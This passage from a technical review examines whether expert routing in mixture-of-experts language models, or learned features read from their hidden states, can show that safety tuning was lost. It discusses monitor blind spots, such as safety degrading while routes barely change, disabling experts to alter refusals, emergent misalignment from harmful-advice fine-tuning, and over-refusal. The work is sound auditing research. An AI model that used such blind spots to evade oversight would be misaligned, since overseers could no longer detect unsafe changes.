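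*RARE* and *RASET* offer three comparisons as evidence. Each comparison changes something related to safety while keeping the topic fixed, and sets the resulting change in routes against the change from one request to another. Both papers compare routes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the pooled top-eight overlap described earlier. They report the same comparisons with the same figures, and *RARE*'s four authors all also wrote *RASET*, so we should treat the papers as one body of evidence, not as a finding and its replication.

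### Refusing and complying with the same prompt

In the first comparison, Zhang and colleagues give the model a harmful prompt followed by a prewritten answer, a technique called teacher forcing. Each prompt has one answer that refuses and one that complies, and they compare the routes of the two answers. As a control, they compare the routes of refusals to different harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusing vs complying: overlap | Refusing vs complying: divergence | Refusals of different prompts: overlap | Refusals of different prompts: divergence |
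|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 0.0434 | 5.34 | 0.2466 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 0.0054 | 5.79 | 0.0309 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 0.0135 | 6.71 | 0.3491 |

In all three models, the routes for refusals varied with the prompt and resembled the routes for compliant answers. If refusals had a route of their own, their routes should be similar whatever the prompt and differ from those for compliant answers.

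The result is also surprising because answers to the same prompt were routed more alike than the refusals in the control, despite probably sharing fewer words. Refusals reuse stock phrases, whereas a refusal and a compliant answer have few words in common. The prompt may strongly influence the routing of everything that follows it, which would be good evidence for the topic view. Or the averaging may affect the two conditions differently, since the divergence compares two answers position by position and stock phrases may not line up. Figures for individual tokens and layers would help to settle this.

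The size of the effect depends on the measure, especially for Qwen3. Going from a refusal to a compliant answer replaced 0.82 experts in Qwen3's top eight, compared with 1.29 between refusals of different prompts. The change of behavior therefore had 64 per cent of the effect of a change of prompt when measured by overlap, but 4 per cent when measured by divergence. The corresponding figures are 3 and 18 per cent for gpt-oss, and 7 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek. Qwen3 is the only one of the three that runs eight routed experts per token, so its overlap figure, which is the least favorable to the topic view, is also the closest to a count of experts in use.

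The design has two further limits. First, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the routes on the prompt are identical in both conditions. The comparison therefore can't test whether routing at the prompt's last token, where Kim and colleagues measured drift, contributes to the decision to refuse. Second, a model can process a compliant answer that it would not have generated. Its hidden states may still represent the request as something to refuse, which could be one reason the routes hardly move.

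### Refusal on harmless tasks

The second comparison tests refusal with harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues put the same refusal-inducing text in front of programming problems from HumanEval, a standard coding test, and requests for translation between Cherokee and English. They then measured routes only on the tokens of the original request. *RARE* also includes comparisons without the added text and comparisons with harmful requests.

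| Pair | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, without vs with added text | 0.0098 | 7.04 |
| Translation, without vs with added text | 0.0346 | 7.68 |
| Coding vs translation, both with added text | 0.3379 | 2.93 |
| Coding vs translation, neither with added text | 0.4149 | |
| Coding vs harmful requests | 0.5217 | |
| Translation vs harmful requests | 0.7072 | |

(The last figure is above 0.693, the maximum with natural logarithms, so these divergences are presumably on the base-2 scale that runs to 1.)

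Changing the task had 10 to 34 times as much effect on routing as inducing a refusal. However, a Python problem and a sentence in Cherokee differ in words, writing system and format as well as topic, whereas the comparisons within a task use exactly the same words. Two different programming problems would be a fairer control. It would also help to know how much routing changes when the added text has nothing to do with refusing.

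The added text also made routing on the two tasks more alike, reducing the divergence between them from 0.4149 to 0.3379. That drop of 0.077 is more than twice the larger of the two shifts within a task, but the comparison is only suggestive because divergences don't add and subtract like distances. We would expect a drop if refusing drew different requests towards some of the same experts, but also if any shared introduction had that effect, which is another reason to test a neutral introduction.

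The two measures disagree here as well, since the added text affected translation more by divergence and coding more by overlap. A model that declines a programming problem because of text in the prompt is following an instruction and doesn't need to recognise anything as harmful, so this comparison tests a style of answer more than safety tuning.

### Harmful intent with the topic held fixed

For the third comparison, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts by hand to remove the harmful aim while keeping the topic and sentence structure. A request about stealing an identity, for example, becomes one about getting a legal identity. The average divergence was 0.1006 between a harmful prompt and its rewrite, 0.2362 between random pairs of the harmful prompts, and 0.2282 between random pairs of the harmless ones.

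The divergence within pairs is 43 per cent of the divergence between unrelated harmful prompts and about ten times the effect of the refusal text on coding requests. *RASET* describes the within-pair divergence as modest, but this comparison gives the topic view the least support of the three.

Some of the 0.1006 probably comes from topic rather than intent, because some of the pairs change part of the topic along with the aim. Among the seven pairs printed in the papers, one turns a request about interfering in someone's marriage into a question about courting a girl, and another changes deceiving a boss to getting a good job.

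Shared opening words also make the effect look smaller. The two prompts in a pair usually start with the same words, which the model routes identically because nothing before them differs, so they add zeros to the average. In the seven printed pairs, about 43 per cent of the words in the harmful prompt come before the first difference. If that proportion held for the tokens in the analysis, the divergence over the remaining tokens would be about 0.18. Random pairs share fewer opening words, so their figures would rise less.

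The comparison can't reliably estimate the effect of intent on routing because it has so few examples and two biases in opposite directions. A larger set of closely matched prompts, perhaps built from XSTest, could provide a reliable estimate if a researcher measured routes only from the first differing word onwards.

### Whether a small change is too small to detect

All three comparisons vary the text and keep the model the same, so none of them tests whether reducing a model's safety tuning changes its routing. Zhang and colleagues alter models elsewhere in the two papers and report that behavior can change while routing stays almost the same. The three comparisons make it plausible that a loss of safety would have little effect on routing, but a model that refuses less because of further training may differ from the original in ways that no change of prompt reproduces.

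They also judge the signal's size against differences in topic, which is the right comparison for some monitors but not others. For a monitor that watches a single model while people send it all kinds of requests, differences in topic are noise, and a signal a tenth as large would be hard to find. But if an auditor runs the same prompts through an original model and a retrained one, the topic is the same on both sides, so the signal only has to stand out from the differences that harmless retraining would cause.

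Suppose harmless retraining produces an average routing drift of 0.010 on a fixed set of prompts, retraining that reduces safety produces 0.016, and a change of topic produces a difference of 0.3. If drift from each kind of retraining is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, a threshold of 0.013 would classify about 93 per cent of runs correctly. The gap between the two retraining averages would still be only 2 per cent of the difference produced by a change of topic.

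Kim and colleagues' results suggest that shifts this small can matter. They measured an average drift below about 0.003 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence. For small changes, the base-2 Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.36 times that quantity, so their largest drift corresponds to roughly 0.001 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, a fifth of the smallest divergence in the tables above. By the standard of the three comparisons, it would count as no change, yet restoring the original routing weights made Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned models less harmful. As the previous section explained, that experiment may not isolate the effect of routing. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because topic can account for most of the variation in routes while small shifts within a topic affect refusals.

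Zhang and colleagues write in *RARE* that their results don't rule out experts associated with particular behaviors. In *RASET*, they also look for safety-critical experts by comparing routing weights on harmful and ordinary instructions. Differences in those weights could come from topic, but the method assumes that routing carries some useful information about which experts matter for safety.

### Harmful and harmless prompts in Mixtral

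*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a course project from outside this group, recorded which experts Mixtral 8x7B selected for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers, so if all were used equally, each would get 12.5 per cent of the selections in its layer. For 216 experts, the share of selections differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups of prompts. Of the others, 22 ran more on harmless prompts and 18 more on harmful ones.

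This fits the topic view that harmful prompts mostly use the same experts as other prompts. But 5 points is a large gap when the average share is 12.5, so a "shared" expert could still run 40 per cent more often on one kind of prompt. Siddiky also chose the threshold after inspecting the data. With ten prompts in each group, some of the 40 larger gaps probably reflect the subjects of those particular prompts. Splitting the harmless prompts in half and counting the large gaps between the halves would have shown how many to expect by chance.

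Siddiky then disabled the five experts most skewed toward harmless prompts and had the model answer 100 harmful ones. Restricted answers, meaning those that refused or gave no meaningful help, fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen answers stopped being restricted and 8 became restricted. An exact test on those 26 changes gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the result could be chance. Disabling a second set of five experts, chosen by how strongly their router weights affected the model's loss, reduced restricted answers from 34 to 22. This time 15 answers stopped being restricted and 3 became restricted, for a p-value of about 0.008.

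The unaltered model gave 24 restricted answers in the first run and 34 in the second, a difference as large as the effect of disabling the first five experts. Siddiky also doesn't report the effect of disabling five random experts, and Sun and colleagues found that random removals can do considerable harm on some prompts.

Harmful prompts used the five disabled experts less than harmless prompts did. If refusals came from experts that the router reserves for harmful requests, disabling them should have had little effect. Siddiky concludes that safety in Mixtral is spread over many experts and layers. General damage to the model would also explain the result, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

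### Words, meanings and formats

The argument so far has not separated topic from wording. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, changing the topic also changes the words, and earlier research suggested that words matter more. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) explains that several previous studies looked for experts that specialise in subjects, but mostly found experts that responded to particular tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs.

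Olson and colleagues designed two tests to separate the effect of a word from the effect of its meaning. The first uses about 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in a different one. For example, a person *carries* camping gear in one sense, and sound *carries* over water in another. The second test keeps the sentence and replaces the word, either with a near-synonym ("glorious" with "splendid") or with a word that means something else ("glorious" with "notable"). If routers responded only to words, routing in the first test would not depend on whether the two senses matched.

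To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance:

score = (*o* − *k*²/*n*) / (*k* − *k*²/*n*)

Here *o* is the number of shared experts. The score is 1 when two routes share all *k* experts and 0 when they share as many as random picks would. In all six models, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, overlap was higher when the meaning was the same. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and tended to be larger in bigger models.

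Routers do respond to meaning, but the average effect was small, at most a few hundredths on this scale. We can apply the same correction to Zhang and colleagues' first comparison, with *k* set to the eight experts they count. For gpt-oss, the score is 0.99 between refusing and complying and 0.56 between refusals of different prompts. For Qwen3, the scores are 0.89 and 0.83. The gap of 0.06 in Qwen3 is not much larger than the differences Olson and colleagues found when one word changed its sense.

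Single examples can show much larger effects. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the routes of "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. The two uses shared only 14.3 per cent of their experts at the first two routing steps, and 33.3 per cent at the third. This is one word in one model, so it doesn't show how much context usually changes a route.

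A neuron-level analysis suggests that both accounts are partly right. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including its expert's routing weight, and kept the top 6.25 per cent for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, such as medical text, shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected for random sets.

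These neurons are scattered over experts that also process other subjects, so a list of the experts in use can look mixed even when the computation inside them is specialized. Some experts hold more than their share of a subject's neurons, and the router tends to favor those experts for that subject. Across experts, the median correlation between the share of neurons held and how strongly the router favored the expert ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 in the six models. Part of this correlation arises because the neuron scores include routing weights. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert runs, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

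Most of the difference between subjects remained when the comparison was repeated using only tokens that occur in every kind of text, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it. This supports the topic view better than a comparison of Python with Cherokee, because the tokens are the same across subjects.

But format matters as well. Within one subject, multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. A refusal and a full answer also differ in format, so a router could route them differently without responding to safety. Coding and translation requests differ in format too, which may explain part of the divergence that Zhang and colleagues attribute to topic.

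### The geometry behind the choice

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation that covers words, meanings and formats together. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two similar hidden states must get similar scores. What looks like specialisation by subject is then a result of how the model arranges its hidden states. They make this precise with a bound. Let Π be the projection onto the few directions in which the model's hidden states vary most. For two tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂,

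‖*Rh*₁ − *Rh*₂‖ ≤ ‖*R*Π‖ · ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*R*(*I* − Π)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖

The left side is the difference in router scores. The first term on the right is small when the hidden states are close along the main directions, and the second is usually small because little variation lies outside those directions.

The bound guarantees that similar hidden states get similar router scores, but different hidden states may get similar or different scores. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in five models. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their results show that similarity is only sufficient.

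Their account also explains why early and late layers behave differently. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in an everyday sentence and in one about code. The overlap fell in later layers, after attention had mixed in more of the context. Some studies may therefore find routing by word and others routing by meaning because they examine different layers.

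Several of their results count against a simple version of the topic view. In one test, they recorded which experts were used for solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by many different language models. Solutions to the same question by two different writers shared only about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, and solutions to different questions by the same writer overlapped about as much. Changing the writer therefore affected routing about as much as changing the question, even though the subject was always mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical routes that Zhang and colleagues report for two very different answers to one prompt.

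When gpt-oss-20b processed two prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, its later layers used almost exactly the same experts for both. The routes separated only once the model began to write its answer. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because gpt-oss always begins its output in a similar way, so the last layers are already preparing the same opening tokens whatever the prompt. They didn't find a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

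Measuring routes on prompts alone can therefore mislead. If unrelated subjects can produce the same late-layer routes, a harmful and a harmless prompt can too, and the match would not be evidence about safety. In a third test, on a model called Ling-mini, pairs of prompts with nearly identical routes led to answers whose routes sometimes stayed close and sometimes diverged sharply, and the prompts' routes did not predict which would happen.

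Wang and colleagues also argue that load balancing affects what a router can respond to. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part *μ* that all tokens share and a part that differs between tokens. If *μ* raised the scores of some experts more than others, it would push every token towards those experts. Load balancing trains the router to use experts evenly, so the scores that *μ* contributes, *Rμ*, become nearly the same for every expert. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which experts are selected, so the router responds to what distinguishes one token from another in the training text.

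Topic may matter so much because most of what a router learns comes from pretraining, when the text differs in subject, language and format but contains few refusals. If safety tuning then leaves the router almost unchanged, as the stable averages for OLMoE suggest, the router would keep responding to those differences. Differences related to safety would affect it only where they coincide with differences in subject, language or format. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

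### How much of a refusal reaches the router

If the geometric account is right, routing can depend on topic, safety or anything else in the hidden state that lies along directions that affect the router's scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) divides the hidden state into a control part, which determines the choice of experts, and a content part, which the router's matrix removes. It also argues that a single expert is too small a unit to interpret, because experts respond to unrelated concepts, while the sequence of experts a token passes through over many layers more closely follows the token's function in the sentence.

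The control part of a hidden state can be very small. Mixtral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, but at most seven independent directions, one fewer than the number of experts, can affect the routing weights in a layer. If two hidden states differed in a random direction, those seven directions would account for an average of 7/4,096, or 0.17 per cent, of the squared length of the difference. Real differences aren't random, and a model with 128 experts per layer has up to 127 such directions. But most of the difference between a request the model should refuse and one it should answer could easily lie outside the directions that affect routing.

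*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* counted how often each expert ranked first on the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. It then searched the hidden states and the outputs of individual experts for the signal associated with refusal. The experts whose use differed most between the two sets of prompts did not reliably indicate where that signal was.

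This supports the first half of Zhang and colleagues' view, that routing is a poor guide to safety, more than the second half, that safety sits inside the experts. Individual experts carried a substantial part of the refusal signal, but the full hidden state, which also contains the output of attention and earlier layers, carried more.

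## The case for reading learned features instead of expert choices

If the full hidden state carries more of the refusal signal than individual experts do, it makes sense to look for lost safety tuning there. On this third view, the choice of experts is a coarse summary of the hidden state, and it is better to read the hidden state itself, usually by breaking it down into features.

The router computes its choice of experts from the hidden state, so a monitor that reads the hidden state should miss little that the choice would reveal. The exception is an edit to the router's weights, which changes the hidden state only after that layer. To detect such an edit, the monitor would have to read later layers too.

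### How much an expert choice can record

OLMoE picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion different choices, or 32 bits of information per token. Describing the same hidden state with a list of 32 active features out of 16,384 allows about 10⁹⁹ different lists, or 330 bits, before we count how active each feature is. Across all 16 layers, OLMoE's expert choices could carry up to 513 bits. These figures are all upper limits, and the extra capacity may have nothing to do with safety.

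*RouterInterp* offers more direct evidence. Features predicted which experts gpt-oss-20b would select with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, much better than token statistics did. Inferring the features from the experts is harder because text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so unrelated kinds share an expert. This sharing may be efficient, since unrelated kinds are rarely active together and so seldom interfere. If fine-tuning weakened a refusal feature that was one of several predicting an expert's selection, the expert might still run because of the others.

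*The Expert Strikes Back* presents a more optimistic view of experts. It found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, which have a single feed-forward network in each layer instead of experts. If each expert also receives only related tokens, we could interpret the whole expert as a module with one job. But *RouterInterp* found a varied mix of features behind each expert, which makes that condition doubtful. Also, neurons that are easier to interpret would be a reason to record which neurons are active inside an expert, which is closer to reading features than expert choices.

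### How an autoencoder turns a hidden state into features

A model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a single number in the hidden state rarely means much by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately to untangle them. The top-*k* version works as follows:

1. It takes a hidden state *h* and subtracts a constant vector *b*.
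2. An encoder matrix *E*, with one row per feature, gives every feature a score: *E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*, where *c* is another constant vector.
3. It keeps the highest few scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, *z*, is the list of active features.
4. A decoder matrix *D*, with one column per feature, rebuilds the hidden state as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*.

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Since only a few features can be active at once, each ideally represents a single concept. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

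The method also applies to mixture-of-experts models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains autoencoders with 16,384 features on gpt-oss and Gemma-4-26B, whose hidden states have 2,880 and 2,816 numbers, respectively. It uses a slightly different rule for step 3. It also uses about 206,000 hidden states per model, all from safe text because the goal is to flag anything unusual.

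Like a router, steps 2 and 3 give every option a linear score and keep the few that score highest, but they differ from a router in most other respects.

| | Router | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Options per layer | Usually 8 to 128 experts | Often more than 10,000 features |
| Goal of training | Predict the next token while using experts evenly | Rebuild the hidden state |
| Effect of selection | The expert runs and changes the output | None on the model |
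| Measure of what the selection misses | None | The reconstruction error |

Routing drift measures the size of a change, whereas a weaker refusal feature would suggest what kind of change it was. However, an active feature is only a description, and showing that the model uses it takes a further experiment. A changed expert choice, by contrast, always means that different weights processed the token.

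Learned features and expert choices may be useful together. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B its own list of 512 features. For each token, their autoencoder could use only features from the lists of the eight experts the router had selected, which cut the candidates from 65,536 to 4,096. It explained 51.8 per cent of the variance in the experts' outputs. A version with the same number of features, organised by the experts' rank instead of their identity, explained 48.1 per cent, and one that shuffled the experts' identities explained 38.7 per cent.

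So expert choices contain information useful for finding features. Part of the advantage comes from the model's design, because each expert's output can vary in at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions, and knowing the expert narrows down which ones. Bistras and Johnson didn't measure how large that part is or test whether people can interpret the features. Their result is compatible with the third view, since expert choices can help locate features and still omit most of the information in them.

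### Comparing two models

The simplest way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to run the same autoencoder on both versions. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) does this for a vision-language model and fine-tuning meant to make it safer, subtracting each feature's activity before fine-tuning from its activity after. However, an autoencoder trained on the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added.

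A crosscoder deals with this by learning one list of features for two models. It reads the hidden states *h* and *h′* of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and produces a single list of feature activities *z*. It then rebuilds each hidden state with a separate set of directions:

*ĥ* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*

*ĥ′* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d′*ⱼ + *b′*

If feature *j* matters in both models, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If it matters only in the fine-tuned model, *d*ⱼ should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as

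Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖*d′*ⱼ‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*d′*ⱼ‖, ‖*d*ⱼ‖))

A value of 0.5 means that the feature's directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 means that the feature has no direction in the original model. Features above 0.9 are treated as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. At 0.9, the original model's direction is a fifth as long as the fine-tuned model's.

An auditor can also skip the dictionary (the set of features that an autoencoder or crosscoder learns) and average the difference *h′* − *h* over many texts. This gives a single vector for the general shift from fine-tuning. But shifts in opposite directions cancel, and rare ones almost disappear. If fine-tuning moved the hidden state only on harmful requests, and these were one in 1,000 of the texts, the average would contain a thousandth of the shift. An auditor interested in safety should therefore average over harmful requests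 separately. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a compromise between averaging and a crosscoder, in which an autoencoder learns features from the individual differences.

### False differences

A crosscoder can make a feature appear to be missing from one model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues traced this to a penalty that the usual training method uses to limit the number of active features. The penalty adds *z*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ‖ + ‖*d′*ⱼ‖) to the training loss for each feature.

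Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and an activity of 3. One shared feature has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two features that are always active together, one for each model, have the same total penalty, 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. Because the penalties are equal, training doesn't favor the shared feature, and the split pair looks like a difference between the models. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero when the concept is present but weak in the original model.

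This problem was common in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. This kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed a follow-up test because they also helped to explain the base model's hidden states. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder without that penalty, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text. A split pair uses up two of those places and a shared feature uses only one, so training favors the shared feature. Most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model in this crosscoder passed the test.

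The objection that features depend on how researchers train the dictionary is correct, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about model comparison in general. Researchers can detect and reduce this error, but they can't yet do so for every error. For example, Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder doesn't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text.

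*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to check whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning itself. Researchers start with an autoencoder for the original model and continue training it in three stages: on the original model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from fine-tuning, because neither the fine-tuning data nor the fine-tuned model alone produced them.

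### What chat tuning adds

The more reliable crosscoder found several features related to refusal in the chat version of Gemma. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to a prejudiced remark but not at all to an example of a harmful request. Someone who saw which of these features had weakened would learn what kind of refusal was at risk, which no measure of routing drift can show. About 40 per cent of the features found only in the chat model activated mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so those positions seem worth monitoring.

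To test whether the features affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's hidden state in the middle layer and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the real chat model. Adding everything the crosscoder had captured closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers and 78 per cent near the start. When they ranked 3,176 features by Δ, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start and the bottom half closed 6 per cent.

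Over whole answers, the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected behavior at least as much as the part it captured. A feature list can therefore miss a lot. The crosscoder did much better near the start of answers, where models usually begin a refusal, so the omission may matter less for safety than for other behavior. The experiment shows what tuning adds, but not that the same features weaken when a model loses its safety tuning.

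### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an audit. It examines 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. For each model, the study took the difference between the middle-layer hidden states before and after fine-tuning and averaged it over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. It then translated this average into related words. Adding the average to the model's hidden states as it generated text made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

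An AI agent used these results to work out what each model had learned. When it could also put five test prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, it identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models. It still identified 82 per cent with no test prompts. An agent that could use 50 prompts but had no access to the differences identified 39 per cent.

The six models trained on harmful advice matter most for safety because such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Without test prompts, the agent reliably noticed the bad data or the odd behavior in three of the six. This is promising for a method that uses only unrelated text, but an auditor relying on it would miss half the cases.

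Narrow fine-tuning may also leave unusually strong traces. When every training example has the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training data and made two of three models better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for getting the general purpose right. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace.

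This is a serious limit when studying lost safety tuning, because a trace can show what a model was trained on without showing whether it still refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that models can become less safe after fine-tuning on general instructions, and data that broad would probably leave a weak trace. They also mixed harmful samples into a much larger set of dialogue summaries. In that case, an average difference might mostly have shown that the model had learned to summarise.

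Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to make crosscoders more sensitive to narrow changes. A normal crosscoder tends to overlook them because they contribute little to the error that training reduces. The new version reserves 80 per cent of its features for differences between the models and adds a separate error term,

‖(*h′* − *h*) − Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(*d′*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)‖²

where the sum includes only the reserved features. It also trains partly on answers written by both models, so that the text itself reflects their differences.

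In each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it found at least one feature that changed the relevant behavior when strengthened or weakened. An earlier crosscoder with reserved features succeeded on six, and one that kept 400 features active succeeded on four. The models trained on harmful advice each had two notable features. Strengthening one of them produced misaligned answers even in the original model, so fine-tuning had probably made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one. (Other research follows such persona features during training, which matters for the question of timing.)

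The other feature was active mainly when a model refused a harmful request, and strengthening it made both models refuse harmless questions. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore affected refusal separately from the tendency to give harmful answers. A monitor that tracked only one of these features could miss a change in the other.

Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, and no feature appeared to belong to one copy more than the other. This is an easy test because identical models have no differences to misread. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would be harder and more useful. They also report a false-positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as a method finding no working feature for a model, which is a miss.

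Features can also help explain why the effects of narrow training spread. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an account in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others that point in similar directions. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the half of a mixed training set closest to toxic features reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing the same number of examples at random produced. Developers can act on this result because it links a change in behavior to particular training examples.

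### A weaker refusal signal in a model that still refuses

Researchers often summarise refusal with a single feature called the refusal direction. To find it, they average the hidden states on harmful requests, average those on harmless requests, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* on harmful requests) − mean(*h* on harmless requests)

A shorter *v* does not necessarily mean that a model has lost its safety tuning. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to state the intent behind every request before answering it. The refusal direction became shorter in both models, but they still refused harmful requests, and did so more reliably than before in adversarial tests.

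This seems to have happened because the signal depended partly on what the model was about to write. Before fine-tuning, harmful requests led Llama to prepare the word "cannot" in its early layers and "I" in its later ones, while harmless requests led to "Here". After fine-tuning, both kinds of request led to words like "first" and "the", because the model always began by describing the intent. It now signaled refusal or compliance later in the answer, so a measurement taken before the answer missed much of that signal.

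When Yeo and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in Llama's hidden states, harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. They infer that the distinction had spread over several directions. This is plausible, but the plot doesn't prove that Llama still represented harm itself, because harmful and harmless requests usually also differ in subject.

The opposite mistake is possible too. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that features for harmful content in two Llama models can stay active in the middle layers when refusal fails. Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are different steps, so a model can still recognise a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it.

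So a model may still be safe when its refusal signal weakens, and it may be unsafe even when its signal for harmful content is strong. A monitor based on features should track recognition and refusal separately, at more than one point in the answer, and check both against what the model writes. This makes features harder to use than the third view first suggests, but monitoring routing has a similar problem. *MESA* changed which experts processed harmful prompts and made DeepSeek safer, so routing drift can also cause false alarms.

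### Access and cost

All these methods require access to a model's internal activity, and most also require the original model for comparison, so someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use them. Measuring routing drift has the same limitation, which is therefore a reason to test behavior but not to prefer expert routes to learned features.

Expert choices have a clearer advantage in effort, because a mixture-of-experts model computes them anyway. For OLMoE, they come to 128 small numbers per token. To learn features, Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, and researchers then had to interpret and test the features. Averaging hidden states takes much less work. The study of narrow fine-tuning needed only 50,000 token positions per model, so an auditor could start with averaging and train a dictionary only if the average looked suspicious.

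A bigger weakness is that every comparison of two models in this section used dense models, which have no router. The autoencoders for gpt-oss, OLMoE and Gemma 4 show that features exist in mixture-of-experts models, but not that these features reveal a loss of safety tuning better than expert choices do. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned copies of OLMoE would be a good test, because their harmfulness rose sharply while their average routing drift stayed small.

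## Can safety change while expert selection stays the same?

Those copies of OLMoE became much more harmful while their routes barely changed, and the three views differ most on cases like this. Comparing routes will find nothing if a model can lose its safety tuning while every prompt keeps the same experts, but it can still work if the loss always changes some routes a little. The router's design limits which changes it can respond to, and experiments that change one part of a model at a time show how much that limit matters.

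### The directions a router ignores

As the Mixtral example showed, the number of directions that affect a layer's expert choices is at most one less than the number of experts, because the softmax ignores equal shifts of all the scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* calls the part of the hidden state that the router responds to router-visible and the rest router-blind. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove equal shifts by subtracting the average row of the router's matrix from every row. In all four models they tested, the number of independent directions left was one less than the number of experts. When they kept only the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions, every token still went to the same experts. (A router with a normalised sigmoid is different, because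 an equal shift of its scores can change the weights.)

| Model | Numbers in the hidden state | Experts per layer | Visible directions, at most | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 8 | 7 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 31 | 1.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 63 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 63 | 3.1% |
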